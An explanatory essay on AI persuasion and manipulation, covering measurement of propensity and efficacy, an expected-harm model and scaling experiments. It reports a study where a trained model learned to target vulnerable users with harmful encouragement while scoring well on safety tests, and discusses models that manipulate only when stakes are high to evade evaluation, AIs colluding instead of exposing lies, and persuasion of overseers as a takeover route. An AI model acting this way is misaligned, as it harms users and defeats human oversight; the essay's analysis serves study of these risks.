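# AI persuasive skill and the danger of a small tendency to manipulate

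## What persuasion, manipulation and propensity mean, and how each is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change people's minds in conversation. They can do this with facts and arguments, or by inventing a deadline, playing on guilt or saying something false. Suppose a model manipulates people in these latter ways only rarely, and its successors do so just as rarely but persuade far better. One could argue that the danger hardly changes, because manipulation is no more common, or that it grows, because each attempt works more often. Deciding between these views requires evidence on both how often models manipulate and how well they persuade, but most experiments so far have measured only how well they persuade.

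### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, whether honest or not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Google DeepMind, where most of the researchers worked, based its later experiments on the same distinction.

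Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) specify in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that it succeeds only if the case survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or mental shortcut, or by misrepresenting the facts, in a way likely to make the person's decision worse. For example, people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so a salesman who warns that a discount is about to end may make a sale that he would not have made by simply describing the price.

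Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. But much manipulation needs no falsehood. For example, a parent can guilt-trip a grown child into visiting using only true statements. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because a person can at least in principle resist persuasion, whereas a coercer takes the choice away with threats or incentives nobody could refuse.

Persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposed definitions into three kinds, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. People commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they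 are hard to miss, which is a problem for an influential account that defines manipulation as hidden influence. Making someone feel guilty about a serious wrong they are planning may not be manipulation, so counting guilt appeals in chatbot transcripts is an imperfect way to measure it.

A human manipulator usually intends the effect, but it is much harder to say whether a language model intends anything. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) avoids this question by defining AI persuasion as a process in which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, with or without intent. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader and the means it uses, so a researcher can look for false urgency in a transcript without first determining what goes on inside the model.

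### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Process harm is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, regardless of what happens next. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person goes on to believe or do. Either can occur without the other. If a chatbot gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and that person then develops an eating disorder, El-Sayed and colleagues count this as outcome harm from rational persuasion. If a chatbot invents a deadline to rush someone and the person doesn't hurry, there is only process harm.

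When a model that manipulates at a steady low rate becomes more skilled, the number of manipulative attempts and the process harm stay the same, but the outcome harm can grow because more attempts may succeed. Someone who cares mainly about respect for users should therefore track how often models manipulate, while someone worried about elections or people's savings should also track how often the manipulation succeeds. The law can put more weight on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Under that approach, behaviour that was legal in an unskilled model could become illegal in a skilled one.

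### Propensity, efficacy and exposure

Propensity is how often a model manipulates in specified circumstances. Efficacy is how much an attempt at influence changes beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group. Exposure is the share of people, or of conversations, that an attempt at influence reaches.

A hypothetical appliance salesman in a town of 10,000 people pitches an extended warranty to 1,000 of them in a year, so exposure is 10 percent. He falsely tells one in fifty of those customers that the offer ends tonight, so his propensity to use the trick is 2 percent, and 20 people hear the lie. If it makes one in twenty of them buy a warranty they would otherwise have refused, the lie sells one warranty a year. If he becomes a much better liar and it works on one listener in two, it sells ten, even though exposure and propensity haven't changed.

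*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Researchers have had more practice measuring capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes the usual indicators of propensity for merely averaging some bias, without a formal model like those that relate a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of the questions.

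DeepMind measures a chatbot's propensity to manipulate as the share of its replies that contain at least one manipulative cue. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight such cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency, and used a language model to look for them in the replies. They measured the propensity under two sets of instructions. The first told the chatbot to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. The second gave it the hidden goal but did not ask for the cues, and told it not to deceive. The rates differed widely, so a reported propensity means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

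A reassuringly low rate of manipulative cues per reply can still mean a high rate per conversation. If a model puts a cue in 5 percent of its replies and the cues fall at random, about 40 percent of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one.

Most persuasion experiments don't measure exposure, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) draw on political science to argue that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and that earlier work had studied almost nothing but acceptance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by giving some users an assistant instructed to argue about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever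 the topic arose naturally. After eight weeks, 40 percent of those users had still had no conversation that mentioned it.

### How a persuasion experiment works

People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot might have changed them anyway, so measuring efficacy takes an experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to talk by text with an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations had a median length of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again. The persuasive effect is the difference between a persuasion group's average final rating and the control group's.

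Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the conversation or from chance. Comparing against the control group removes the effect of anything that would have shifted the ratings without the conversation, including answering the same question twice. Researchers can also use the first rating to adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

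The meaning of a result depends on what the control group does. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group read information cards that were also one-sided, so a finding of "no effect" there means the chatbot did no better than the cards. The same chatbot might well look stronger when compared with a chat about nothing in particular.

Some evaluations skip the before-and-after comparison and ask raters how persuasive a text seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgements when it assessed its o1 model, because perceived persuasiveness rarely corresponds to actual changes in people's views.

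Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation but call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because a participant who changed position may have responded to the honest arguments in the conversation, the manipulative cues, or both. Unless an experimenter varies the cues at random and holds the rest of the conversation constant, efficacy measures persuasion as a whole rather than the effect of the cues.

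### How to read the results

A percentage-point effect is the difference in average agreement, on the 0 to 100 scale, between people who faced a persuader and the control group. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 60, the effect is 10 points. Everyone in the second group could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them could have moved by 50 while the rest did not move, so a 10-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

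Other studies report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it allows comparison between studies with different answer scales. Velez and colleagues report one effect in several units. A single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved participants by 0.36 standard deviations, which was 0.49 points on their five-point answer scale, or about 12 percent of the scale's range. When they recoded one of the questions as a hypothetical ballot, the same conversation shifted 21 percent of the vote. Effects on votes and effects on ratings are not interchangeable, even though researchers report both in percentage points, because a small change in rating can move a neutral person into support.

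The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating an effect of 0.2 standard deviations as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though he called these thresholds arbitrary, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out. Social psychologists typically find smaller effects. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as the equivalent thresholds for that field, which would make the effect of the basic-income conversation medium. Small effects can still matter a great deal when the stakes are high. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides by 0.1 standard deviations.

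DeepMind reports odds ratios, which suit yes-or-no outcomes such as signing a petition. Odds are the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it does not, so a fair coin has odds of 1 to 1. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and 1.0 means no difference. Readers can easily overestimate the effect behind a large odds ratio. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* works through a malaria-testing trial in which 73.8 percent of people with a subsidy took the test, against 51 percent of people without one. The odds ratio is 2.7, but people with the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to take the test. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare.

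Most of these studies also give a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the range includes zero (or 1.0, for an odds ratio), chance could explain the result.

### Scale, pretraining and post-training

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, a computer tunes them to predict the next fragment of text, using trillions of fragments. Most of a model's information about language and the world comes from this stage.

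Post-training is everything done after a model's initial training to shape its behaviour, such as teaching it to hold a conversation or refuse certain requests. It can also aim directly at persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models on dialogues that had already changed people's minds, and separately trained a scoring model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more candidate replies.

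Model scale means size, measured by the number of parameters or the computation used in pretraining. Researchers compare scales in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Commercial models of similar scale can differ considerably in post-training, so researchers can learn little about the effect of scale by comparing large and small models unless their post-training is the same.

### Where the worry came from

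People worried about AI persuasion before most of the evidence existed. Around 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the state of the art, people who wrote about AI risk imagined chatbots that promote an ideology and software that coaches its owner in persuading someone. Some of them expected AI persuasion to improve slowly, with defences improving alongside it. They still thought it mattered, because they feared that a society that reasons a little worse would handle all its other problems a little worse.

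Burtell and Woodside explained why AI systems might become more persuasive than people. An AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. It does not tire, it has no reputation to lose, and in many settings it costs less than a person. But it has no body or first-hand experience, and people may distrust it. Burtell and Woodside warned that if AI systems became more persuasive than 99 percent of humans, people's beliefs could come to depend on those systems or on the few people who run them.

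Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast in an October 2023 post, which *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces. He predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this could have "some very strange outcomes". Superhuman persuasion should mean persuasion well beyond what the best human persuaders achieve, but authors use different thresholds. Tadepalli applies the word to models that beat champion debaters in experiments, a lower threshold than some of the stranger outcomes Altman had in mind would seem to need.

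Two years later, on the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. A slight bias in a widely used and very persuasive system might be enough to cause accidental persuasion, even if nobody had a hostile plan.

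## Why a constant tendency could do more harm as persuasion improves

A slight tendency to manipulate could also do more damage as a system becomes better at persuading people. One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A model sometimes manipulates people in ordinary use.
2. Its successors manipulate just as often in the same circumstances.
3. The successors persuade better, and at least part of the improvement makes their manipulation more likely to succeed.
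4. The number of people exposed and the harm from each success do not fall enough to cancel the improvement.
5. The successors therefore do more harm in total, although their tendency to manipulate has not changed.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the four claims before it. The first requires very little to be true, because popular models answer so many people. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the arithmetic for harmful outputs of any kind: a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give about one harmful answer a day. A developer who tried a few thousand queries before release would probably see none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad behaviour. They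 found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast the behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

### A simple model of the harm

Expected harm is the harm one would see on average if the same circumstances came up many times. For manipulation by an AI model, it is the product of five factors:

expected harm = conversations × exposure × propensity × probability of success × harm per success

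Exposure here is the share of conversations in which the model tries to influence the person, honestly or not. Propensity is the share of those attempts in which it manipulates. The probability of success is the chance that a manipulative attempt leads the person to a belief or action they would otherwise have avoided. Harm per success is the average damage from a successful attempt, in money, health or some other measure.

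A hypothetical shopping assistant holds 10 million conversations a day and tries to influence a purchase in 1 percent of them. One in 1,000 of those attempts is manipulative, or 100 a day. If 2 percent of those 100 succeed and each success costs the buyer 500 dollars, the expected harm is 1,000 dollars a day. These numbers are invented, as are those in every other worked example of the model.

Because the factors multiply, the harm stays small if any one of them is very small. Exposure may often be the small factor. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, where the topic seldom came up, covert persuasion moved users' views about a tenth as much as one open conversation did.

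Most experiments measure the average change of opinion, not the probability of success. Suppose a persuader's effect varies from person to person in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people sign a petition only if they move by more than 20 points. An average effect of 5 points then persuades about 7 percent of them to sign, and an average effect of 10 points about 16 percent, so doubling the effect more than doubles the signatures. If people need to move by only one point, the same doubling raises success from about 66 percent to 82 percent. How much a larger average effect increases harm therefore depends on how far people start from the decision.

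### What the manipulator needs

If a model's tendency to manipulate stays the same but it becomes five times as likely to succeed with each person it tries to manipulate, the increase in harm depends on how many people the manipulator has to win over. This holds whether the manipulator is the model or someone directing it.

If the harm to each person doesn't depend on how many others are persuaded, total harm rises in proportion to skill, as it did with the warranty salesman. When the shopping assistant's success rate rises from 2 percent to 10 percent, the harm rises from 1,000 dollars a day to 5,000.

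Improvements in persuasive skill matter much more when a committee has to be unanimous. Suppose five trustees of a charity must all agree before it funds a fraudulent project, and the model talks to each of them separately. If it has a 10 percent chance of persuading each trustee, its chance of persuading all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If it has a 50 percent chance with each, its chance of persuading all five is one in 32. That is 3,125 times as high, because the fivefold improvement applies once for every trustee.

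This calculation assumes that the trustees decide independently. If four of them always follow the chair, the model needs to win over only the chair, and its chance rises just fivefold. If the trustees compare notes and spot inconsistent stories, its chance could be lower than calculated.

At the other extreme, a fraudster might need just one of 100 wealthy people to back a worthless scheme. If each person has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 100 refuse is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so the fraudster finds a backer about 63 percent of the time. Raising the chance per person to 5 percent increases this only to about 99 percent, so most of the danger was already present when the persuader was weak.

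| What the manipulator needs | Success per person | Result | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person counts separately | 2% to 10% | 2 to 10 successes per 100 attempts | 5 times |
| All five members of a committee | 10% to 50% | 0.001% to 3.1% chance | 3,125 times |
| At least three of the five | 10% to 50% | 0.9% to 50% chance | 58 times |
| Any one of 100 people | 1% to 5% | 63% to 99% chance | 1.6 times |
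| Any one of 100, with a weaker persuader | 0.1% to 0.5% | 10% to 39% chance | 4.1 times |

The danger therefore depends as much on what the manipulator needs as on how skilled it is. Requiring several people to approve a decision protects very well against a weak persuader, but this protection also weakens the most as persuasion improves, although a committee is still safer than any one of its members deciding alone. Where deceiving any one person is enough, watching for gains in persuasive skill could mean acting too late. Reducing the number of attempts, or limiting the damage one deceived person can cause, would help more.

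### Two meanings of a "fixed" tendency

A "fixed tendency" to manipulate could describe two kinds of model that pose very different dangers. One manipulates in a constant share of its responses, regardless of who the user is. The other has a constant goal and manipulates only where that serves the goal.

In the charity example, a model with an independent one-in-100 chance of trying to manipulate each of the five trustees would try it on all five in about one of every ten billion such committees. Even a highly skilled persuader would therefore almost never swing the vote this way. A model whose goal depended on the grant could try it on all five every time.

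Even if an AI system's goals stay constant, its rate of manipulation can also jump when its skill improves. In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses when an AI system would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways its makers did not intend. Besides a motive, it matters how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, what the system would have to do along the way and how good its best alternative is. An employee tempted to steal through the company's payment system faces a similar choice. Carlsmith observes that societies limit crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong. If theft suddenly became easy, there would presumably be more of it, even if nobody's morals had changed.

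The same reasoning applies to manipulation. Suppose successful manipulation gains a model 4 units toward its goal, failed manipulation loses it 1 unit because someone notices, and honesty gains or loses it nothing. At a 10 percent chance of success, manipulating loses half a unit on average, so the model stays honest. At 30 percent, it gains half a unit, so the model manipulates whenever it has this choice. The break-even point is 20 percent. An evaluator who tested the weaker model would correctly record a propensity of zero, but using that result for its successor would badly underestimate how often the successor manipulates.

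A tendency to manipulate can also depend on the person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users. Some users asked the model, acting as a therapy chatbot, about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged those urges. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them from background hints that they were gullible or overdependent. It encouraged their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

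The experiment shows that training can produce such targeting without anyone asking for it, but not how common it is in real products, because the users were simulated and the model was small even for 2024. Targeting can also make the harm model underestimate the number of victims. Suppose a chatbot manipulates only the most vulnerable 2 percent of users and succeeds with half of them, while the same tricks would work on nobody else. An experiment that tried those tricks on randomly chosen users would find a success rate of 1 percent. Multiplying that by the 2 percent propensity gives 2 victims in every 10,000 users, when there are really 100. To avoid this error, the probability of success has to be measured among the people the chatbot targets.

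A low measured rate of manipulation is less reassuring if the model manipulates only when the stakes are high. Suppose testers examine 1,000 conversations and find no manipulation. If the model manipulates at a constant rate, that rate is probably below 0.3 percent, and it will manipulate in trivial and important conversations alike. If it manipulates only when the stakes are high, the testers may not have included any such conversation. A model that manipulated in one conversation in 10,000, always the most consequential one, would pass this test about 90 percent of the time. Testers who suspect that a model has a constant goal would do better to build situations in which manipulation would advance that goal than to collect more ordinary conversations.

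### Whether honest skill carries over to manipulation

A model might become more persuasive only because it knows more and explains things better. Those strengths should help most when its claims are true, and might do little to make a guilt trip or an invented deadline more effective. In that case, the third step of the argument would fail.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models persuade better when they argue for the truth. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued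 for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two changes could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o changed beliefs by about as much in both directions. However, large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 percent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

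When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its case for the conspiracy raised belief by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before, while its case against remained about as effective. Much of the model's power to mislead had therefore come from being free to make false claims. But belief still rose, which suggests that a persuader can also mislead with mostly accurate claims, perhaps by choosing which ones to mention.

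These experiments suggest that a persuasive model can also persuade without the truth. They don't show how much a model's skill at manipulation grows as its honest persuasion improves, because they compare honest and dishonest uses of the same model rather than weaker and stronger models. Lying about a conspiracy is also only one form of manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues found that models which used manipulative cues more often were not consistently more successful. But harm can grow even if only part of the improvement carries over to manipulation. If the shopping assistant's honest success rate rises from 2 percent to 10 percent and half of that gain extends to manipulation, its manipulative success rate rises from 2 percent to 6 percent, and the harm triples.

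### Whether people, institutions and rival AIs adapt

People learn to recognise a trick after falling for it a few times, and institutions write rules against it. If they adapt as fast as models get better at persuasion, attempts to manipulate them may not succeed more often.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently accurate adviser 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the accurate one 38 percent. Arguing for the truth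 helped advisers only when participants had been very confident of their first answer.

People who use an assistant for months might learn more about it than they would in five conversations. But many important decisions get slow feedback or none. A buyer may never find out that a cheaper product was just as good, and nobody can rerun an election to see whether a policy argument was sound.

Feedback can even work against the user when manipulation is rare. People stop following an adviser that is always wrong, as they did in the experiment. But an adviser that misleads in one conversation in 1,000 gives good advice in the other 999, and each good answer gives the user a reason to trust the next. Jones and colleagues found that a record of accuracy increased people's reliance on AI advisers more than on human ones. A low propensity to manipulate could therefore make each attempt more likely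 to succeed, although the simple model treats propensity and the probability of success as separate factors.

Other AI systems could help by correcting false claims. Costello and colleagues used a second GPT-4o conversation to correct the false claims that participants had heard in favour of a conspiracy. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. If a correction like this undid four of every five successful manipulations, it would cancel a fivefold improvement in skill.

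However, the researchers told every participant that the first model had misled them, and then provided the rebuttal themselves. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that outside an experiment, a second AI system would have to be in a position to see the lie and would have to expose it rather than collude. A user who watched two trusted systems contradict each other might then side with the one they preferred, or assume that one had made an ordinary mistake. Cautious users might also lose out to rivals who trust their systems and work faster. The essay suggests positioning AI systems with conflicting goals so that they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one system coordinate. Rebuttal seems to work well when it reaches people, so its value depends on how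 often it reaches them.

### Whether better training lowers the rate

There is some evidence that developers can also train models to manipulate less, which would make the tendency fall rather than stay constant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracies, whereas the ordinary version of GPT-4o had nearly always complied. But these were open requests to mislead people, and a model could refuse them and still manipulate unprompted.

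How far the rate would have to fall to offset a fivefold gain in skill depends again on what the manipulator needs. For the shopping assistant, cutting the rate to a fifth is exactly enough. With the unanimous committee, if the rate measures how often the model launches a campaign against all five trustees, it would have to fall to 1/3,125 of its former value. Where persuading any one of 100 people is enough, cutting the number of such campaigns to a fifth would more than offset the gain, reducing the harm by over two-thirds.

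A lower measured rate of manipulation may also overstate the improvement. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training of their manipulative models, harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the models did better on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Newer training methods may work better, but developers can find out only if their tests include the situations in which the old behaviour appeared.

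### Whether slight superiority is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the same kind of forum, argues that an AI system could be dangerous with persuasive skill far short of mind control, which doubters often picture and dismiss as impossible. Revolutionaries and dictators have taken over countries with human abilities, so an AI system might only need to match them. It could support many human allies at once, put more effort into those who made progress, and wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. The essay adds that some people already act against their own interests under the influence of chatbots, and that the people who run or oversee AI systems would be obvious early targets, because influence over them could bring influence over systems that many others use.

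In the essay, a friend of the essayist thought that people notice something strange and push back. The essayist answers that dictators have taken power and kept it for life despite such resistance. But most people who try to seize power fail, as the essayist concedes, and the successful ones had armies, parties and grievances as well as a gift for persuasion.

Supporting many allies at once resembles the case in which any one of 100 people will do, but that calculation assumes that a failure does not affect later attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of exposure, which ends the campaign. The manipulator's overall chance of success is then at most 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, however many times it tries, compared with 63 percent for 100 attempts without any risk of exposure. Raising the chance of success per attempt to 5 percent raises the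 overall chance to 33 percent. A society that notices and reacts to manipulation is therefore much safer from a weak persuader, but its risk grows by a larger factor as the persuader improves.

In the comments, one reader objected that persuading others has affected people's reproductive success for a very long time, so evolution has probably honed the human mind for persuasion far more than for mathematics. AI systems might therefore surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but it does not show that AI persuasion has a limit, and the same reader noted that language models were already fairly persuasive in writing.

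Another reader argued that persuasion often takes more than words. The cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and the same sentence has a different effect coming from a large, frightening man than from a child or a machine. Others replied that AI systems can produce images, video and sound, and can recruit charismatic people to speak for them. The objection is still a reason not to treat success in a text chat as evidence of cult-like control, but it applies less to ordinary fraud, where text alone often works.

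A third commenter thought that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for influence and power would spread out. That would require roughly equal access to the best systems. Someone replied that a small group controlling very expensive machines could use them to concentrate power instead.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* considers a more capable system, one better than people at every job that can be done remotely, and its argument depends less on eloquence. In its main example, a politician's AI adviser, which has been right many times, falsely accuses one of the politician's trusted colleagues. Many of the adviser's surprising claims have been true, so the politician has no special reason to doubt this one. The adviser also summarises the documents that might contradict the accusation, and the politician's staff rely on the same system. The essay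 concludes that people would have to be constantly vigilant, whereas the AI "only needs to succeed occasionally" on particular decisions.

The best reply in the comments compared such systems to human technical advisers. Experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI advice to cause similar problems unless events became so complicated that leaders had to defer to their advisers on nearly everything. The essay's author answered that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers and leaves them to do most of the thinking, while one AI system could advise many of them and control much of what they read. The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable systems, but objected to calling this persuasion because it hardly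 depends on persuasive skill.

An earlier essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, also left open whether to treat persuasion as a threat of its own, as one example of how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, or as a background change in society. The choice affects what researchers should measure. A short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can show how well it argues, but not how readily someone would accept a rare falsehood from an assistant that had given them good advice for a year.

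## Experiments with single written messages from small and large models

If a model's successors are just as inclined to manipulate as it is, the extra harm they do depends largely on how much better they persuade. Developers long improved language models mainly by making them larger, so researchers have tried to measure how much persuasive skill size alone adds. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this using written messages and almost 26,000 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but some models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the best commercial models of the time, which were probably more than twenty times as large.

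### Comparing 24 models

To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the researchers trained each of 22 open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) on the same 10,000 general-purpose examples of instructions and good answers. The models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and had previously only been pretrained. They came from five families (Pythia, Qwen 1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), and models within a family mostly shared a similar design and similar training text.

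This brief training could have put the open models at a disadvantage, so the researchers first ran a pilot with 2,325 people. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness between their versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and Meta's own version, which had far more extensive post-training. For comparison, they added two leading commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The sizes of these two are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each in the main analysis.

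Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, 720 in total. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, tightening the border and letting terminally ill patients end their lives. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults each gave their opinion on one position. About three-quarters of them first read a message by a model, 5 percent read one by a human, and 20 percent read nothing. The human messages had proved persuasive in an earlier experiment.

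A message from a model of average size for the experiment, 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.8 points on the 100-point scale. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a further gain of about 2.9 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 4.3). The result held when the researchers left out the smallest model, allowed for differences between model families, or assumed that the commercial models had a trillion parameters.

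The gain from model size also varied by issue. Messages about affirmative action had little effect, and larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Messages had a much larger effect on the issue of privatising veterans' healthcare, where model size also made more difference. Size may therefore have improved persuasion by a similar proportion on both issues.

### What a logarithmic relation means

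The researchers' main analysis fitted a logarithmic relation:

persuasive effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 2.3 to the logarithm, and so adds 2.9 points to the effect, whatever the model's original size.

Increasing a model's size from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 9 billion parameters and gains 2.9 points. The next 2.9 points require another 90 billion, and the 2.9 after that require another 900 billion. A logarithmic relation therefore means diminishing returns, because each extra billion parameters gains only a tenth as much as it did at the previous stage. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so each equal gain requires about ten times as much computation as the last, and more if the developer also adds text,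 as developers usually do.

If persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of model size, it has diminishing returns but no upper limit. If developers made their models ten times larger every three years (an arbitrary rate), their messages would gain 2.9 points every three years for as long as the growth continued. Each gain would cost more than the last, but persuasiveness would improve at a steady rate.

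### Diminishing returns or a ceiling

The researchers first released their results in June 2024 as a preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024). The preprint claimed both a "log scaling law" and an "imminent ceiling" on gains from larger models. These claims are hard to reconcile, because extending the logarithmic line from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add another 5.8 points. The published version is more cautious. It drops the word "law", says that models may soon reach an effective ceiling, and compares five curves to see which fits best.

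The comparison used three measures, and lower is better on all of them. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) combine how well a curve fits with a penalty for flexibility, which is heavier in BIC. The third measure is prediction error, which the researchers calculated by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others.

| Curve | As models grow, persuasion | AIC above the best | BIC above the best | Prediction error |
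|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | levels off | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | levels off | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | gains the same with every tenfold increase | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | gains slightly more with every tenfold increase | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | levels off | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens towards a maximum, fits best overall. It beats the logarithmic curve fairly clearly on AIC but only barely on BIC, and the two predict models left out of the fit about equally well. Yet curves that fit the data similarly give very different forecasts for larger models. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more. The power law would allow a gain of perhaps 5 points.

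Other evidence on flattening is mixed. The researchers had planned from the start to check whether the logarithmic line bends, and they found no sign that it does. They chose the five-curve comparison only later, which makes it more exploratory. The top of the curve depends heavily on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, because the open models stop at 72 billion parameters. If these two have about 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggested, the case for flattening is stronger, since they would have gained little from being so large. But their companies gave them different post-training. If that training made them less persuasive, the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to size. The researchers thought this unlikely, because both models readily wrote the political messages, and training that weakened persuasion would probably also have weakened useful skills such as argument.

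Comparisons between individual models are less precise than the overall trend. Only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, so the lack of a significant difference between it and Claude 3 Opus doesn't show that they were equally persuasive. The logarithmic line predicts a gap of 4.7 points between models of 7 billion and 300 billion parameters. The true gap may be smaller because the curve flattens, or Qwen may have been persuasive for its size.

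The researchers estimated a maximum persuasive effect of about 12 points, averaged across issues. The evidence is much stronger for small gains among the largest models than for this maximum, which no model in the experiment was large enough to test.

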